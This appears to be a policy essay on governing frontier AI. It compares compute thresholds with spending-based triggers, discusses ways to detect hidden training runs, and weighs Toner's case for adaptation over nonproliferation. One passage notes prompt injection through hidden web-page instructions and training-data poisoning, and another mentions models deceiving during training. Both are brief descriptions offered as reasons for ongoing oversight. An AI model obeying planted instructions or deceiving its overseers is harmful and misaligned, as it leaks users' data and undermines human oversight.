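A well-funded firm that hides its training is the difficult case. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that developers could exceed existing compute thresholds using hardware below proposed registration limits. This would be cheap for low thresholds but would cost billions of dollars at 10^26 FLOP. A firm that spent billions would have investors, suppliers and many employees, any of whom might reveal the training. If it sold the model, customers and researchers would soon see how capable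 it was and ask how the firm had trained it. Hiding makes more sense for a firm that intends to use the model only internally.

The firm would also need a reason to hide. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Few companies would organise a secret multibillion-dollar project to avoid those requirements. Under an international ban, however, a developer determined to exceed the limit would have to train in secret. The four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that set numerical limits would prohibit training above thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Ball's prediction that attempts at strict control will drive AI development "into the dark" is therefore a weak argument against today's disclosure laws but a much stronger one against a ban.

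Regulators can easily detect a training run by an open collective that publishes its work. Anyone could read how large Covenant-72B was and how its participants trained it. It is harder to decide who would have the legal duties if such a run crossed a threshold. SB 53 counts the computing power that a developer itself uses, and each participant might have used only a small part of the total. The European Commission's guidelines are more helpful because they say the coordinator of a collaboration is usually the responsible provider, though this works less well for a network without an organiser.

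A collective with little revenue would not face California's civil fines even if the state identified a responsible developer, and better monitoring of data centres would not change that.

### Ways to find hidden training

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, which would help officials track chips after the first sale, whether the owner kept them in one building or many. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that limits and licences tied only to training compute will need continual adjustment. A registry would avoid most of that adjustment, though officials would still have to decide which chips to include. The main difficulty would be keeping it accurate, because there are millions of these chips and owners resell, move and scrap them.

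Governments have begun to collect some of this information. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but their shipments must be included in monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there must disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. None of these measures creates a registry of chips inside the United States.

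Location verification would check where a chip is after its sale. In one design, the chip replies to a message from a server whose location is known. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This can show that a chip is not in China, but not what it is computing.

The Chip Security Act would require checks on advanced chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The committee's version gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

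Chip makers disagree with the bill's supporters, and perhaps with each other, about whether tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this. But around the start of December, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. This makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for large customers that cooperate.

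Inspections can show more than a chip's location. The Chip Security Act lists "periodic" on-site audits as one way to comply. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

Inspectors could also examine what chips have been doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) analyses a scheme in which each chip regularly saves a snapshot of its work and inspectors check a random sample of chips. The paper proves that a developer cannot lower its chance of being caught by spreading the run over more chips for less time each, because inspectors are then more likely to pick a chip that took part, which makes up for each chip holding fewer snapshots. If 1,000 out of 100,000 chips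 hold a snapshot from an illegal run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

This is a strong answer to Ball's third step, but it assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from and that the chips save accurate records. It would also give inspectors access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. No AI law in force requires such a system.

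Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden project no matter how its owner has arranged the hardware. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30% of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation. It still needed House approval and does not appear to have become law. Reports of secret training fall instead under SB 53, which protects employees with safety responsibilities who report violations of the law or certain catastrophic dangers. Protecting whistleblowers costs the government little, but it depends on an employee knowing what the project is and being willing to speak.

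Information sharing among cloud providers is the most direct remedy for compute structuring. If the reporting limit is 100 units and a customer rents 40 from each of three providers, none has to report, but an office that receives all three records can see the total of 120. The providers would have to disclose confidential information about customers, including many far below the limit. The office would also need to know when customers with different names have the same owner.

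The November rule provides some visibility. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But these records go to the chip suppliers, and the rule does not create an office where cloud providers combine their data. A firm that owned its hardware would not appear in cloud records, so officials would have to find it through a chip registry, an inspection or an employee.

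## Regulating the company instead of the model

Chip registries, inspections and shared cloud records are ways of finding training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to depend less on finding them. They propose placing legal duties on any company that spends more than a set amount a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever models it trains. They call this entity-based regulation, and the test for which companies it covers is an entity-based trigger.

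Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a statute defines covered research and covered developers. Covered research is any work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. A covered developer is an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems.

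### Why a company might be easier to track

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies and their budgets to change much more slowly than the models do. The European figures support their expectation about companies, since the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew quickly but only a dozen developers made them.

Like a compute threshold, a fixed spending trigger would cover more companies over time if research budgets kept growing. In Epoch AI's median scenario, spending on hardware for the largest training run triples each year. If research budgets grew as fast, a company that spends $120 million a year on research now would pass $1 billion in two years. Coverage would expand more slowly than under a compute threshold, because training compute grows faster than spending.

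Officials without technical training should find a budget easier to follow than a count of operations. A compute rule has to specify whether synthetic data, failed runs and parent models count. Research spending already includes most of these, since the developer pays for them, which also makes a spending rule harder to game. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers can hide much of their work if a count covers only the final training run, or leaves out repeated computation and abandoned versions.

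But spending is also hard to define. A large technology company may use the same chips and engineers for a general-purpose model and for a system that recommends videos. If it spent $1.4 billion on the two together, the law would cover the company if it assigned three-quarters of the cost to the general-purpose model ($1.05 billion), but not if it assigned two-thirds (about $930 million). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a spending test that counts money whether a company books it as an immediate expense or as an investment, but its definition has no rule for dividing shared costs.

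A high spending trigger exempts small companies and lets an agency concentrate on a few large ones. Compute thresholds do this too at first, but as compute prices fall, a start-up will eventually cross them even if its budget stays fixed below the spending trigger.

Ball gave another reason in an earlier Hyperdimensional post, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute is a cost, so developers try to use less of it even without regulation. He contrasted compute thresholds with laws that use a company's size, such as the Dodd-Frank Act on banking. This argument supports a trigger based on revenue or assets, which companies want to increase. It gives little support to the trigger he later proposed with Ramakrishnan, because research spending is also a cost.

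### Banks and medicines

American law regulates medicines mainly product by product, but many of its banking rules depend on characteristics of the bank itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, for example, that the Federal Reserve scrutinizes banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets.

Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk arises. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and once a medicine is on the market, its maker can rarely make it more dangerous. A bank, by contrast, provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

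They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank. Users find ways around its safeguards. A web page can contain hidden instructions that make the system reveal private data, and an attacker may have planted material in its training data that makes it malfunction months later. Tests before release cannot establish that the system will stay safe, so the developer has to keep watching for such attacks.

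The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers. An open-weight model is closer to the medicine, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people have downloaded.

### Risks that belong to no single model

Some dangers at a frontier company have little to do with how much compute went into any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples:

- A foreign government steals a poorly guarded algorithm and uses it to build powerful models of its own.
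- An employee whom the company failed to vet sabotages its safety systems.
- A company uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger depends partly on the staff, software and other models working with it.
- Hundreds of small models, each far below the threshold, work in parallel on parts of one task.
- A highly capable model has no dangerous biological knowledge, but a weaker model at the same company does, and the two together are more dangerous than either alone.

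If the law's duties cover the whole company, officials can ask how it protects its research, vets its staff and supervises internal use of its models. They also no longer need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find in any model they are training, storing or using. Companies would also report major decisions made between regular reports, whether or not they considered the result a new model.

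However, these advantages come from the duties, which a compute threshold could also trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a statute could apply to any developer that had trained one model with 10^26 operations, or with $100 million of compute, and then regulate everything the developer does. They call this a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep the drawbacks of counting compute. The case for replacing compute thresholds therefore depends on whether spending identifies the right companies more reliably than compute does.

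### Criticism of entity-based triggers

The main published criticism of this approach came three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by a working group that advised Governor Newsom, calls generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in AI. The working group gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small but important developer that such thresholds can miss. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. The thresholds can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

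Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the report but do not answer this criticism directly. Their trigger does not resolve the DeepSeek example, but it avoids part of the criticism because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI. It would exclude an established manufacturer with a small AI project and cover a laboratory with few employees and enormous computing bills.

They do respond to a broader version of it. If dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and a law that covered only the biggest spenders would not be enough. They reply that such a law would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose their own risks, such as sophisticated deception during training. They admit that they have no very good answer for everything behind the frontier. One possibility is a separate entity-based scheme, if only a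 manageable number of companies could build the dangerous systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long.

The Center for Data Innovation proposes that a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and keep it up to date. It wants Congress to use this definition instead of compute or spending. This would be closer to what legislators care about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. Thresholds based on compute or spending don't create this incentive.

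### Four companies that are hard to classify

Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million a year and builds very capable models. A $1 billion spending trigger would not cover it, but a compute threshold would if one of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The laboratory could afford that if 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

A laboratory as efficient as DeepSeek could escape both the spending trigger and the compute trigger. The formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, would give only 6 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 even if every parameter counted, and the model uses just a fraction of its parameters for each token. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) helps explain why the two triggers can both fail. While better models came mainly from larger pretraining runs, regulators could find the leading developers by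 tracking scarce resources, particularly compute and energy. As progress depends less on larger pretraining runs, those resources become worse guides, and so does money. A compute trigger can still catch a laboratory that spends little, but only if the laboratory does a very large training run.

Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based. A spending trigger could also reach foreign developers, but officials would find the figure harder to check. A private company abroad may not publish its research budget, and $1 billion pays for more engineers where salaries are lower. Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if the company publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, so a compute threshold is better for foreign developers, at least those that publish these details. Neither trigger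 makes it easy to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

A company might also try to split itself up. If it divided a $1.5 billion research budget equally among five subsidiaries, each would spend only $300 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example through common-control tests in banking. They also expect a split like this to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

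Legislators can require affiliates' figures to be added together, but the wording matters. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts companies under direct or indirect common control. The federal bill's definition, as introduced, mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a literal reader could leave out a subsidiary that the company owns directly. This omission is probably a drafting mistake.

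No affiliate rule covers an independent start-up that uses a minority investor's chips at a discount. The start-up's spending would look low, but a compute threshold would count all of its computing operations, whoever paid for them. Two companies that train the same model in turn can still be a problem for a compute threshold.

The last case is a company that spends heavily on AI but is not at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition should exclude a carmaker with a $2 billion driver-assistance programme, because its system has a narrow purpose. The definition would cover a company that spent $1.2 billion on a general-purpose model, even if the model turned out mediocre. A compute threshold would cover that company only if it used enough computation, and the threshold is harder to dispute than a test based on the company's aims. I think compute is clearly the better test here if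 the goal is to cover frontier models, but less clearly so if legislators also care about how a company with a billion-dollar research programme protects its work.

### A training run with no company behind it

An entity-based trigger works least well for a collective that trains a model over the internet. Suppose 1,000 people each spend $100,000 on a training run of 10^26 operations. No participant comes near $1 billion, and their combined spending is only a tenth of that. A compute threshold would at least identify the model as important, but someone would still have to carry out the legal duties.

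New York's law partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could treat the whole collective as one frontier developer. The law does not specify how members would share the work of publishing a report, or whether someone who contributed eight chips for a week would be responsible for what the others did.

Legislators could name a responsible party instead. The obvious choice is the organiser, who is usually the responsible party under the European Commission's guidelines. If a project has no organiser, they could choose, for example, whoever runs the program that accepts or rejects updates, or whoever publishes the finished parameters. Both have some control over the result, but the people running the program might be another group of strangers, and the publisher might have had no part in the training.

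The websites and cloud companies that make a model available are easier to find than the collective that trained it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests measuring how people use AI by collecting information from companies that host models, because the developers of open models may not have it. Legislators could also give hosts some safety duties, such as reporting incidents. However, a host could not test a model during training and might not know how the collective had trained it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's amended law treats only those that train frontier models as covered developers, so a company that only hosts or uses someone else's model has no duties under it.

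### How enacted laws combine the two

California, New York and Illinois use compute to decide who is a frontier developer and revenue to decide how much that developer has to do. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's original act defined a large developer by compute, and that the amendment replaced this definition with California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue.

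California, New York and Illinois all count affiliates' revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds the states' definitions materially identical, so a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it operates there. For now, this avoids the patchwork of state definitions that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared.

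These laws already contain some of the company-wide duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan want. In New York, a large developer's safety framework must describe its internal governance and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. The developer must also normally send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months. But these duties still concern frontier models. The cybersecurity provision protects unreleased model parameters and does not mention secret algorithms, so a company could comply and still protect its most valuable research poorly.

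New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. According to McDermott, a large developer in Illinois generally cannot develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, and it faces penalties of up to $1,000 a day for failing to comply. New York's statement must list anyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer, which should help officials identify affiliates. Each state gets a list of large developers, but the list includes only those that register.

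The laws impose the heavier duties only on developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test, so they cover fewer companies than either test would alone. A company that earns $10 billion a year has no duties if none of its models exceeds 10^26 operations. A laboratory that trains enormous models for its own use and sells nothing does not count as a large developer, because it has no revenue. The second gap matters more, since secret internal use is one of the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company-based law should cover.

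Congress has moved closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure. The draft that lawmakers published in June 2026 used $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, keeps the 10^26 threshold but defines a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The spending requirement averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. A higher tier, with stricter outside assessment, begins at $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue.

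The spending test improves on the states' approach, but a laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from the large-developer duties, however much it spent. The bill would also let officials raise its thresholds as frontier models advance, but not lower them if cheaper models acquired a dangerous ability.

Some proposals would regulate frontier AI through a body like those that oversee stockbrokers. Lawfare describes a plan in which every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules, and a government agency would supervise the body. Legislators would still need a criterion for deciding which companies have to join.

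At first, both triggers rely on companies to recognise that the law covers them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide this for themselves, and widespread non-compliance followed. The table compares the two triggers on the four questions of administrability.

| Question | Compute threshold | Spending trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Can lawmakers define it? | Yes, but only with detailed rules on what counts | Yes, but they have to separate general-purpose AI from other research |
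| Can developers measure it? | Usually, and before training begins | Usually, from accounts and budgets, once there is a rule for shared costs |
| Can officials detect a breach? | Only with access to records or hardware, unless the developer publishes enough detail | More easily for large companies with audited accounts; poorly for foreign laboratories and collectives |
| Does it keep its purpose? | Only with frequent changes | For longer, but it misses more capable developers as costs fall |

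A law could also join the two tests with "or", so that it covered any company that either spent $1 billion a year or trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this option but do not develop it. The law would then apply to a big spender with no revenue and to a smaller laboratory that did one very large training run. Officials would have to administer both definitions, and a laboratory efficient enough to stay below both thresholds would still be exempt.

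## Toner's and Ball's arguments against nonproliferation

A laboratory that stays below every threshold in a disclosure law avoids publishing some documents, but a similar gap in a nonproliferation policy could defeat its purpose, because a single group with a dangerous model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Officials would have to find nearly everyone who could build or obtain such a model, and keep finding them as the technology got cheaper. Toner and Ball both think nonproliferation is the wrong way to deal with misuse, though for partly different reasons.

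### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang treat hostile governments and terrorists as separate problems. They argue that governments can deter each other because each could sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They think a similar group with expert guidance from an AI system could do far more harm, especially with a pathogen that spreads by itself.

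Arms control already works by restricting ingredients, such as enriched uranium and the precursors of chemical weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to restrict the ingredients of dangerous AI in a similar way, with three groups of measures:

- Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips and the recipient, and officials would check that owners really destroyed obsolete chips instead of reselling them. A chip's built-in software could also disable it unless it regularly received a fresh authorisation, or let it connect only to other chips on an approved list.
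- Information security means protecting research ideas and model weights, another name for a model's trained parameters. The aim is to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. The paper calls it implausible to keep everything from the most capable foreign intelligence services, and warns that trying would drive away foreign researchers. It does propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.
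- AI security means safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter both questions and answers, and verify identities so that a real virologist could get fuller access. Government experts would test the safeguards. If someone used a model to cause great harm, the law would presume that its developer was partly responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any of these measures to be foolproof, so they rely on several layers. If three layers each stopped 80% of attempts, fewer than 1% would get past all three if the layers were independent, but they are not. Once someone publishes a model's weights, information security has failed and users can also remove the model's safeguards, which leaves only compute security.

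The paper therefore relies heavily on restricting chips. It argues that this would substantially limit rogue actors, because chips are physical objects and because the correlation between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance is above 95%. Toner's argument starts from the point that this correlation shows more compute makes better models, but not that the compute needed for a particular ability stays the same.

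### What Toner accepts and what she rejects

Toner replied the same year in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an essay for her newsletter Rising Tide. She sets out the reasoning she opposes in five steps:

1. AI is becoming more advanced, including at coding and scientific research.
2. At some point this could make it much easier to carry out massively harmful attacks, such as hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new bioweapon.
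3. The world has enough people with bad intentions that some will try.
4. Society cannot reliably prevent such attacks at present, and even one could be catastrophic.
5. The only way to manage the risk is a strict nonproliferation strategy that prevents wide access to these models.

Toner thinks the first four are basically right and rejects only the last. This separates her from many defenders of open-weight models, who in her view stop once they have shown that control would be draconian and ineffective. If AI can help people commit mass murder, that danger remains even when one remedy is shown to fail.

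Researchers disagree about how close that danger is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing studies and found them "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. A few months later, OpenAI reported that some of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a statement that Toner cites. *How to solve AI biosecurity* treats the speed of that change as more alarming than any single example. But a model's test scores don't measure how likely an attack is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to tell whether AI is lowering them. If the danger turned out to be small, the case for both nonproliferation and Toner's large defensive projects would weaken.

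Toner argues against the fifth step. She says that reaching a given ability gets much cheaper after someone reaches it first, and that preventing misuse means keeping people from that ability regardless of who has the best model at the time. Controls must therefore, in her view, cover more and more people while becoming less and less effective. She concludes that society should use the time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare for it.

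### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever systems are the most advanced at the time. A government that wants to know how fast AI is progressing has a frontier target, and can concentrate on the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid, and the cost of reaching it falls over time.

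Suppose the first model with that ability costs $100 million to train. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, which is within the range of estimates given earlier, another developer could reach the same ability for about $1.2 million after four years and about $140,000 after six, even if chips got no cheaper. By then, a small business could afford what only a few large companies could at first.

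Toner says that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. But her comparison combines the cost of training a model with the cost of running one that somebody else has trained. Published weights remove the training cost for everyone who downloads them, but not the cost of running the model. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people practical access to it, since they still need computing infrastructure to use the weights.

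DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require nine of them, and a gaming card has far less. This is a real obstacle for someone with only a home computer, but a small one for a group that can rent nine H100s for about $650 a day, assuming a price of $3 an hour per chip.

Hardware costs matter more for some kinds of misuse than others. A hacker who runs thousands of copies of a model at once to search for weaknesses needs thousands of times the computation of a single copy. Someone who wants advice on a biological weapon may need only one copy for a few weeks. Limits on hardware could therefore reduce the scale of AI-assisted hacking for some time but would do much less about the biological threat. They would protect even less if a smaller model later acquired the same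 ability. The objection doesn't refute Toner's first premise, although costs may take longer than she suggests to fall to the level of an ordinary laptop.

### Bombs that need ever less uranium

Toner uses a thought experiment to show how enforcement would have to change over time if rules targeted a fixed level of capability. In it, nuclear technology keeps advancing, so that a bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors could begin by tracking large quantities of uranium and the few facilities that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

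Toner gives no numbers, but invented ones show how quickly the task would grow. If a bomb needed 30 kilograms of uranium at first and the requirement fell tenfold every two years, a bomb would need only 3 grams after eight years, which is roughly the amount in a tonne of soil.

| Year | Uranium needed | Soil that contains this much | Whom inspectors would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 kg | 10,000 tonnes | Mines and enrichment plants |
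| 2 | 3 kg | 1,000 tonnes | Every firm that handles uranium in bulk |
| 4 | 300 g | 100 tonnes | Laboratories, small dealers and large landowners |
| 6 | 30 g | 10 tonnes | Anyone with a garden |

The ban on building a bomb is the same in every row, but enforcing it takes a few dozen inspections in year 0 and constant surveillance of ordinary households in year 6. The inspectors would also miss more violations, because they could not watch every garden as closely as they once watched an enrichment plant.

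The equivalent for AI would be to start with the largest data centres, move on to any company that rents a few hundred chips, and end with gaming computers. Toner thinks export controls on chips cannot stop someone from stacking eight of them in a basement. The lockable chips that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would have to become standard in consumer hardware, and the older chips already in people's homes would lack the lock.

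The analogy assumes that the requirement keeps falling. It might level off if a particular dangerous skill needs a model above a certain size. Controls could then stop expanding once they covered the hardware for a model of that size. Nobody knows what that minimum size would be for the abilities that worry Toner, so a government would have to set up its controls without knowing it.

A defender of nonproliferation can also reply that controls are useful while they last. A ban that keeps a dangerous ability from spreading for three years prevents three years of attacks, whatever happens in the fourth. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a leaky control is worthless, but not to Toner, who favours delay and objects to making indefinite prevention the main goal.

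### How well AI fits the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn respond to leaders of Google DeepMind and OpenAI who had pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for governing AI. They see three differences between AI and nuclear technology.

AI has many more ordinary uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and whose most important geopolitical use is in weapons. Because AI is useful in almost every industry, tight controls on it would burden far more people who mean no harm.

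Access to AI is also harder to restrict. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and a group of countries that controls the supply can decide who gets it. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this supply chain is concentrated, but they expect China to replicate it in time and point out that better algorithms partly make up for weaker chips. Trained models are software, which people can copy without limit.

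The last difference Toner and Ball draw between nuclear weapons and AI is that a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and having even an old bomb changes how other countries treat it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This argument is convincing for competition between states but less so for terrorism, where there may well be a threshold. If a model can guide a novice through a dangerous task from start to finish, an old copy of it, like an old bomb, remains dangerous for as long as defences stay the same.

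Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This approach makes sense for companies that want to sell safe products, but a terrorist group would ignore the standards, so the proposal leaves most of the misuse problem to other policies.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine what enforcing AI nonproliferation would require. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Without such a bottleneck for AI, they argue, governments would have to keep adding controls, first on open-weight models, then on access to models that run on companies' own servers, and then perhaps on the publication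 of research. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to specify where they would stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues had partly answered this a year earlier. They would ban open release only above a set level of ability, and they prefer making developers liable for harm over requiring licences to develop AI. But the uranium thought experiment also applies to their ban. Even if the level stayed fixed, the number of developers able to reach it could grow from five to five hundred, and officials would have to watch all of them.

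Kapoor and Narayanan also recall the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software through export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The episode illustrates well how hard software is to contain and how much damage a ban can do. It is less useful for judging whether a government should accept that damage to prevent a pandemic, because the harm that officials feared from encryption was much smaller.

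These critics of the nuclear comparison agree with Toner that restrictions can gain time. Horowitz and Kahn describe export controls as creating a window before competitors catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, though they expect only months. The critics disagree with Hendrycks and his co-authors largely about what governments should do with that time and how much freedom to give up for more of it.

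### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee that bad actors will have a certain ability, and ends when the ability is widely available. If researchers can forecast a dangerous ability six months before any model has it, and it becomes widely available 18 months after it first appears, the buffer is 24 months.

Toner would lengthen the buffer by using better forecasting to start it earlier and limited restrictions to end it later. Leading companies already run uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and she wants more work of this kind. Developers tend to keep their most advanced models private, with open equivalents following months or years later, and she is happy to call this nonproliferation if others do. In the example, a forecast three months earlier and an open release six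 months later would extend the buffer to 33 months.

Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for one ability, helping novices create known pathogens. She thought the evidence was clear enough to forecast models that could do this, and that work on defences should start immediately.

She suggests preparing for hacking by teaching critical infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face and helping them change their security practices. Governments could encourage companies to build the abilities of the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers get the same abilities. Governments could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

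Toner's biological examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She would also invest in vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, in factories that can produce them quickly, and in better systems for detecting outbreaks. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

Most of these measures would be useful even if AI never helped a terrorist. A stockpile of masks, for example, works equally well against a natural pandemic. This makes the spending easier to justify to people who doubt the forecasts about AI. Stephanie Batalis, a biosecurity researcher whose work Toner credits for several of the ideas, warns that concentrating on AI may draw attention away from existing gaps in biosecurity (Batalis, in *AI and Biorisk*).

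Cybersecurity offers some evidence that adaptation can work. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and that anyone can download them. Defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix flaws first. The two researchers admit that earlier transitions were painful and that for a while teenagers could take major websites offline.

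### Whether defence can keep up

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in the two areas that matter most, pathogens and critical infrastructure. A pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems often run software that operators cannot easily update, because the system has to stay on or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Defenders have to fix every weakness, since an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defence can win where updates are frequent, as with the Chrome browser. They would let technologies that favour defence spread freely, and would restrict those that favour catastrophic attacks.

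This is the most serious objection to relying on adaptation, and a longer buffer only partly answers it. Two years may be enough to stockpile masks, but it is probably not enough to replace the control software in thousands of water plants. Some people reply that defenders will always have the newest models and can use them against attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but only as one part of the preparation. A better model can find a flaw in a water plant's software within hours, but the operator may still have no safe way to shut the plant down and fix the flaw.

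The argument that one attack may be enough depends on how many groups have access to a dangerous model. Suppose 20 groups have access, and each has a 1% chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is about 18%. If the model spreads to 200 such groups, the chance rises to about 87%. To bring it back to 18%, defences would have to cut each group's chance of success tenfold. These figures are invented, but they show how restrictions and defences can substitute for each other. Adaptation requires defences to improve about as fast as access spreads, and even an 18% yearly risk would be terrible.

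Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances. She still thinks adaptation is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

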